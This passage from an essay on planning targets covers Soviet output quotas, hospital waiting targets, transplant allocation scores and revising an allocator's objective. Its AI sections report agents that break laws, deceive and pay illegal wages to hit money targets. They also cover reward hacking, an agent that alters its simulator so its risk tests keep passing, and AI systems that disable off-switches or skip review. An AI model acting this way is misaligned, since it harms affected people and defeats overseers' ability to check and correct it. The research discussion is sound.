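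So changing the unit changed which products managers favoured but didn't stop the distortion. This evidence doesn't show that market prices would have failed in the same way, because customers in a market can refuse to pay 3 roubles for a patterned pane, while Soviet producers had a guaranteed buyer whether the product got better or worse.

In a September 1965 speech, *On Improving Industrial Management*, prime minister Aleksei Kosygin (1965) complained that the index of gross output led factories to make poor, unwanted goods that sat unsold. That index was a total in roubles, although people often quote such complaints as evidence against planning in tonnes. To give customers more influence, Kosygin proposed judging enterprises by the goods they sold and by their profits, and setting fewer targets from above. For labour, an enterprise would get only a total for wages instead of four separate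 targets.

But he didn't trust sales and profit alone, since the economy also needed particular products, so enterprises would keep targets for the most important goods. A sales target stops a factory from earning credit for chandeliers sitting in a warehouse. But when goods were short, customers often had to accept a poor product because there was no other supplier, and a sales target does little to prevent that.

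### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Soviet records rarely show what would have happened without a target. English hospitals provide better evidence from another physical target, measured in hours. From 2004 the health service expected emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) studied the effects in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*.

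Every English hospital had the same four-hour limit on waits, so researchers couldn't compare hospitals with and without it. Instead, they used the sharp spike in waiting times just before four hours. They looked at patients whose waits were far from the limit to estimate the smooth distribution that would exist without it, then compared that with the actual distribution. The limit shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also distorted treatment, because doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, which ended their measured wait. Yet mortality among affected patients was about 14% lower, and the evidence suggests that shorter waits were the reason.

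A spike just before a deadline therefore doesn't prove that a target did more harm than good, and a manager who saw only the spike might have abolished a rule that saved lives.

Other English targets did clear harm. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital sacrificed an unmeasured outcome to improve a measured one, as the theorems on omitted attributes predict. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had falsified their recorded times.

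### AI agents with money targets

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests whether language models break rules to meet economic targets. Its benchmark has 828 cases in five settings: managing investments, making markets, giving financial advice and credit, setting wages, and running an online platform. The model acts through software tools, for example by placing a trade or setting a wage. A case counts as a violation if the model breaks a numerical rule, deceives someone, discriminates or misuses private data.

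All eight models broke rules. Violation rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-5.4's rate was 10.7%. These rates exclude decisions in which the model took no action. Even when nobody asked for or encouraged a violation, the rates were between 10.1% and 29.5%.

Testing an agent only by asking it to misbehave can miss violations that occur when it is pursuing a target. In the cases about limits on risky investments, no model broke the limit when a user explicitly asked it to. When given only a target for returns, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of cases, and two others did so in more than 30%.

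Ling and colleagues also ran some agents for 30 periods, making the target harder every ten periods for one group and leaving it unchanged for another. In the wage setting, the legal minimum was 2,320 yuan and the final target was to pay 2,200, so an agent had to miss the target or break the law. In the last ten periods, five of the eight models paid illegal wages in 47% to 100% of decisions, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. In the investment setting, every model obeyed the limit at first. Once the models could no longer meet the target within the rules, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, and GPT-5.4, which had kept to the minimum wage, broke the limit every time. No model broke the rules in either setting when the target stayed the same.

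The agents in these experiments had targets in money, such as returns and labour costs, so physical units can't have caused the gaming. A conventional solver with the minimum wage among its constraints can't return a plan with lower pay. If the cost target is also a constraint and can't be met at that wage, the solver reports that no plan is feasible. A language model given the minimum wage in its instructions can still propose lower pay. An allocator built around a solver can also go wrong if a language model writes the constraints and loosens one without disclosing it.

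### Keeping two quantities in balance

Agents can also neglect something the objective does include. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks without any story or map. Each model did each task ten times, in runs of 100 steps. At each step, it saw the current quantities, chose how much to add or harvest, and received a reward that correctly reflected the goal.

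In one task, the model had to keep two stocks near their targets while random changes pushed them up or down. The stocks were independent, so it was possible to keep both near target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second stock rise 287 units above its target by step 28. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By the end, the stock was nearly 11,000 units above its target. When there was only one stock, both models held it steady without much trouble.

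In another task, the model could harvest 10 units a step, divided between two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest almost evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it harvested only the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other, when an even split would have given 615 of each. An explicit hint to balance the two goods helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units of one and 1,105 of the other.

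The agents scored badly by the measure they were given, so this isn't a case of Goodhart's law. A solver with the same reward would have kept the two goods close together. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models copied their own recent actions, or that training had taught them to add up goals linearly, which often makes it good enough to pursue only one. They tested neither explanation and published examples of failures instead of failure rates. Much stronger models have since replaced the two they used. These agents often failed only after a good start, which is a reason to run any new model for hundreds of steps before trusting it with a town's food and clinic.

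AI agents don't always raise a score as far as they can. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to make language models run faster, lists three main behaviours, including reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended work) and settling too early on one approach. One agent stopped experimenting after a restart ran out of memory, although it had a working server and plenty of time left.

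### Bonuses and objectives

A Soviet manager made heavy chandeliers because his bonus depended on tonnes. He might have preferred to make good ones, and he would have had little reason to keep making heavy ones if his superiors had stopped rewarding weight. A solver that maximises tonnes receives no bonus, and selects the heaviest chandelier because that design scores highest on its objective. It will stop only if somebody changes the objective or adds a constraint.

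A solver is easier to manage than a human manager in some ways. Harrison describes how managers complained about their targets, hid spare capacity and produced less than they could, so that planners would expect less of them. A solver gains nothing from an easier target and uses all the capacity in its data. But it doesn't have to persuade colleagues, worry about angry customers or do extra work to find a loophole, as managers did. A solver would switch the town's glassworks from 4 mm to 2 mm panes the first time it ran, a change that managers might make gradually over years.

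The town would probably face both kinds of behaviour at once. Farmers and glassmakers would report their hours and output to an allocator. If their rations or pay depended on those figures, they would have the same reasons to exaggerate as Soviet managers had. The allocator would then follow the figures exactly. Language-model agents add another risk, because they can break a rule to reach a target even though nobody pays them to.

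### When more targets help

A common response to gaming is to add another target. This can work when the designers know what is missing and can measure it. Bristol Eye Hospital would have had less reason to cancel follow-up appointments if there had been a waiting-time target for those appointments too.

Combining targets works less well when they are all totals. Suppose the town requires both 10,000 square metres and 100 tonnes from its glassworks. That takes all 1,000 hours and fixes the average thickness at 4 mm. But the works could meet both targets by making 5,000 square metres at 2 mm and 5,000 at 6 mm, with none of the 4 mm panes that builders want. This plan meets the targets as well as the right one does, so a solver will avoid 4 mm panes if that is even slightly easier. A single target for 10,000 square metres of glass at 4 mm would do better than both totals.

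Extra targets also make it more likely that no plan can meet all of them. If the town raises its target for 4 mm glass to 11,000 square metres, the works needs 1,100 hours but has only 1,000. It can admit the shortfall, report glass that doesn't exist, or make panes 3.3 mm thick and label them 4 mm. Harrison notes that Soviet managers faced so many conflicting demands that even honest ones had to know which rules to break. Ling and colleagues' agents faced a simpler conflict, between a wage target and a minimum wage, and most of the models broke the law.

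More targets can't stop false reporting, because each one adds another figure that somebody can falsify. In 1960 officials in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks, with 50,000 square metres of housing, as finished, although the buildings had no floors, plaster, water supply or heating, and some had no roofs. A target for roofs would have helped only if somebody had inspected the buildings, which the officials who accepted them should have done.

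## Testing and revising the objective

The officials in Cheliabinsk could have found the missing roofs by visiting the buildings. An error in an objective is harder to see, because a solver returns a plan whether or not the objective makes sense. A specifier can check the trade-off rates, the weights and the strangest plans before anyone acts, but can check deliveries and side effects only once a plan is running and reports come in.

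### Reading off the rates

The specifier can find an unstated exchange rate between two quantities by raising one by a unit and calculating how far the other must fall to return the score to its starting value. Someone the plan will affect should then say whether they would defend that rate.

The United Nations Development Programme ran into trouble when it revised its Human Development Index (HDI) in 2010. The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number per country. The revision replaced the average of the three scores with the cube root of their product, so that a high score on one could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much income the new formula treated as equal to a year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the answer was $0.51 of annual income per person, so a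 policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's HDI. This happened because Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that 51 cents raised it by as large a percentage as an extra year raised the life expectancy score. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, said it was wrong even to calculate such rates. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which makes no sense if trade-offs are irrelevant. Ravallion is right about this, but sensible rates aren't enough. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that an alternative Ravallion proposed has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. A specifier should therefore also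 rank a few whole plans and check whether the order looks right.

This check can't detect a good that the objective omits, because an omitted good has no rate. A low rate can also mislead. Marklund and colleagues showed that even a small reward for a means to an end, such as building work, can dominate the plan if the allocator can collect it every week.

### What a floor costs

A floor has a trade-off rate too, although the council never states one. Suppose the town has only the powered way of growing food, counts a tonne as 4 visits, and requires at least m hours of maintenance a week. The best plan is then

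F = 100 + m/8 and V = 300 − 3m/4, if m is at most 400

F = (1,000 − m)/4 and V = 0, if m is more than 400

| Maintenance floor (hours) | Tonnes | Visits | Score in visits | Cost of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 700 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 112.5 | 225 | 675 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 125 | 150 | 650 | 0.25 |
| 399 | 149.9 | 0.75 | 600.25 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 150 | 0 | 600 | 1 |
| 500 | 125 | 0 | 500 | 1 |

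Up to 400 hours, each extra hour of maintenance reduces the value of the town's output by the equivalent of 0.25 visits, the shadow price of labour while the town makes both goods. At 400 hours the clinic has closed, so any further hour must come from the farm, where it would have produced a quarter of a tonne, worth 1 visit. If the council raises the maintenance floor from 380 to 420 hours without otherwise changing the rule, the first 20 hours reduce the value of output by 5 visits and the next 20 reduce it by 20.

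The number of visits given up for the last hour of maintenance can also jump while the floor stays the same. Suppose the floor is 300 hours, and the power station's weekly output rises from 900 to 1,200 MWh. The farm can now use all the remaining labour, so the allocator closes the clinic. The last hour of maintenance now means giving up 1 visit instead of 0.25.

Solvers report this loss as the floor's shadow price. The specifier should also check how far the floor can move before the shadow price changes, because even when it is 0.25, the next hour may bring a loss four times as large. The council still has to judge for itself what maintenance is worth, since even a full set of shadow prices doesn't measure that.

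### Finding where the plan flips

The next step is to vary the weights. In a weighted sum, the smallest change in one weight that reverses the ranking of two plans is the difference between their scores divided by the difference between their amounts of that criterion. If a tonne of food counts as 4 visits and there is no maintenance, a plan with 100 tonnes and 300 visits scores 700, and a plan with 150 tonnes and no visits scores 600. The second plan has 50 more tonnes, so it wins once the weight on food rises by more than 100/50 = 2, to above 6. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for 85 retired coal sites, which form 3,570 pairs. An allocator has far too many plans to compare in pairs, but a linear-programming solver can report the range of weights over which its chosen plan stays best.

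A small change to an objective's weights can greatly affect who ranks highest. In 2026, US officials raised the weight on placement efficiency in the lung allocation score from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion, according to *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the change with data on 3,917 candidates. In their model, 23.9% of those who had ranked in the top ten for a donor lung fell out of the top ten, the trade magazine RT reports.

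Varying one weight at a time misses changes in the plan that occur only when two weights move together. It also doesn't show what happens when the list of options or criteria changes. Cabral and colleagues built tests for rank reversal into Scikit-Criteria, an open-source Python library. One fault they describe is a ranking that changes when analysts remove a criterion on which all the options score the same.

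### Looking at extreme plans

Some errors that nobody noticed in the objective are obvious in a plan. The specifier can ask for every quantity that is at zero, at its floor, or outside the range in the town's records, and check those first. It also helps to run the allocator with each weight set unusually high.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses simulations known to produce such plans. In one, the objective for a pandemic planner omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the planner keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected. In another, a controller that gives insulin to a diabetic patient saves money at the expense of the patient's health. In a third, self-driving cars that maximise average speed on a motorway block an on-ramp so that other vehicles can't join. Anyone watching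 the traffic would see the blocked ramp, though few people would have predicted it from the objective.

The check is weaker for a plan covering thousands of goods, where a harmful change may be one row among many. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch a failure once they have found it, but can't list every failure in advance. In their electricity grid example, the agent that loosens the safety limits also alters the simulator so that its software keeps passing the risk tests. The town should therefore keep its test software where the allocator can't change it.

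### Checking a running plan

Once people are carrying out the plan, the specifier can compare their reports with a mass or energy balance. Suppose the farm reports 120 tonnes but its meter shows only 675 MWh. At 6 MWh per tonne, that is enough for 112.5 tonnes, so either the farm has found a method that uses less electricity or it has overstated its output by 7.5 tonnes. The meter can't be used to detect invented hours of maintenance, because greasing a pump by hand uses no electricity. It also can't show whether the food was fit to eat.

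Indicators that the allocator isn't rewarded for can reveal some of what the balance misses. A rise in breakdowns would show the town that somebody had skipped the maintenance, even if the timesheets recorded it as done. A real example is the US lung score, which took effect on 9 March 2023. The results for its first three months, in HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, were mostly good. Transplants rose by 15.9%, and the number of patients who left the waiting list because they had died or become too sick fell from 52 to 30. But transplants to patients with blood type O fell from 308 to 276, although simulations had predicted that these patients would do better.

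Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, trace the error to the simulation, which allowed type O patients to receive lungs from donors of every blood type. These patients need a type O donor, so the simulation made them look much easier to match than they were. In September 2023 officials raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5 out of 100, with smaller increases for types B and A. The transplant rate for type O patients then rose by 29%, but it was still the lowest of the four blood types.

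Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start. In the first six and a half months, about 58 more type O patients would have received lungs, while about 48 fewer type A patients and 10 fewer type B patients would have. Total deaths on the waiting list would have been about 105 either way, with roughly 5 fewer among type O patients and 4 more among type A. An official who tracked only total deaths couldn't have found the error. The overall figures also stayed good, with waiting-list mortality falling 29% over the first year, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*.

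The monitoring caught this error because somebody had decided to count transplants by blood type. It would have missed harm to any group that wasn't counted separately. An indicator also stops being an independent check if managers earn bonuses for improving it.

### Updating the objective at intervals

Officials corrected the lung score after seeing its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe what an optimiser does to goods left out of its objective, and the second half of their paper covers when corrections like this one work.

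One of their remedies is to require the agent to leave everything outside the proxy unchanged. The agent must then track the full state of the world, including things nobody has listed, and they expect this to remain difficult.

Their other remedy is for a person to review the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing. Between two of them, an agent could ruin an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from omitted goods only what it can use for the goods in the proxy. They then define

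sensitivity of good i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

A good's sensitivity is how much people gain when a little more of the limited resources goes to it. Their Theorem 3 considers a proxy that covers the goods with the highest sensitivities and values them correctly, given the current levels of everything else. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also makes people better off, because it moves resources from goods where they currently help less to goods where they help more.

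The guarantee ends when the world has changed so much that other goods matter more, so people have to update the proxy before then. If they do, each step is an improvement until the goods in the proxy are as sensitive as the most sensitive good outside it.

Suppose again that m hours of maintenance are worth 5√m visits and the town starts with 200 hours. One more hour of maintenance is worth about 0.18 visits, while the same hour in production is worth 0.25, so an objective that counts only food and visits is right to move hours from maintenance to production at first. If the allocator moves 50 hours a week, a council that meets weekly can stop it after two weeks, when maintenance is at 100 hours and an hour is worth the same in either use. A council that meets every four weeks finds that maintenance has fallen to zero and the total has dropped from 721 visits to 700. To get this right, the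 council only needs to judge which use of an hour matters more that week, which is much easier than writing a formula for every possible level of maintenance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's strongest result combines the two remedies. At each review, people put only the most and least sensitive goods in the proxy, and the agent holds everything else fixed. They prove that this process leads to the best possible state. The proof relies on diminishing returns and a convex set of feasible plans, so a town whose farm and clinic share one hall could get stuck at a worse plan.

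### Uncertainty, limits on change and frequent replanning

Designers can also make the allocator treat its objective as a guess. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an AI system that aims only to satisfy people's preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them from what people do. For example, the allocator might assign a 70% chance to a new plan being worth 100 visits more than the old one and a 30% chance to it being worth 150 fewer.

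Act at once: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

Ask a council that always judges correctly: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

If the council judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 70 − 115e. Above an error rate of about 39%, the allocator does better by its own estimate if it doesn't ask. An allocator that is certain the plan is good never gains by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, an AI system will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. Even an uncertain agent, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide if it has another source of the same information.

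*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a system that uses this approach to assist a player in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But an allocator won't ask about maintenance if none of its candidate objectives includes it, even when the allocator is unsure whether a tonne counts as 3 or 4 visits.

A limit on change can protect goods that nobody has listed. Suppose the town provides 112.5 tonnes of food, 225 visits and 100 hours of maintenance, and the council forbids the allocator to change food or visits by more than 10% a week. The first new plan provides 108.75 tonnes and 247.5 visits, which leaves 70 hours for maintenance. The second leaves 37 hours, and the third leaves less than one. The limit slows the error but doesn't correct it, because each week's change is measured from the previous week's plan. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general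 point that, in AI training, a penalty for departing from a reference limits how far the system moves but not in which direction.

Measuring change from a fixed plan would protect maintenance for longer, but it would also block improvements. Measuring from the starting state can penalise an agent for changes it didn't cause. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so inaction carries no penalty. For an allocator, doing nothing might mean nobody gets fed, so continuing last week's plan is a better baseline.

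Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method that corrects the objective itself. The method generates the plan that scores best under the current objective, and an evaluator chooses between that plan and a reference plan. The method then adds a correction to the objective, mostly by lowering the reward for whatever made the rejected plan score too high. With the number of comparisons allowed, it matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations, including methods that only kept the system close to the reference, and it worked even when the reference was randomly generated. However, the choices came from the simulated true objective, with some random error, so real people might choose less accurately. In the insulin task, results also got worse when the system optimised the repaired objective for longer.

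Frequent replanning corrects errors in the data but not in the objective. If the objective leaves out maintenance, the allocator will omit it from every new plan. If each plan covers only a week, the allocator never accounts for wear on the power station, because the effects come after the plan ends. The town can avoid this by making a new year-long plan every night and carrying out only the first day. It still needs the council's reviews to find out what the objective has left out.

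### What revision costs

Officials took 202 days to correct the lung score after it came into force, even on an accelerated timetable. The last 76 of those days came after the lung committee had seen the monitoring report. An allocator that replans every night would make 202 plans in that time. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, but they take up people's time, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) treats interventions that are too frequent as a problem, along with those that come too late.

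People can also manipulate the revision process. If farmers know that the council raises the weight on food after a shortage, they can hold back deliveries before a review. Control over the weights matters even when nobody cheats. The separately adjustable weights that Valapour described made both the correction for type O and the 2026 change easy. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*, a campaign page against the change, says that the network's board voted for it without first asking for public comment and against the unanimous advice of the lung committee. Public comments on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* date the vote to 20 November 2025 and the emergency amendment to 7 May 2026. The board may have had good reasons, since shorter journeys make transplants easier to arrange, but the modelling suggests that patients with blood type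 O, whom the earlier revision was meant to help, lost the most priority.

Reviews also fail when people approve plans they can't assess. The transplant network adopted the lung score with the help of a simulation whose error nobody had noticed. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game* considers agents that know things about their proposals that a supervisor can't observe, such as a robot that has inspected its workspace. An allocator that has searched millions of plans is in the same position. If it gives the council 1,000 rows to approve overnight, the council's error rate could easily pass 39%. It would do better to show the rows that changed most and the food or visits lost to each change.
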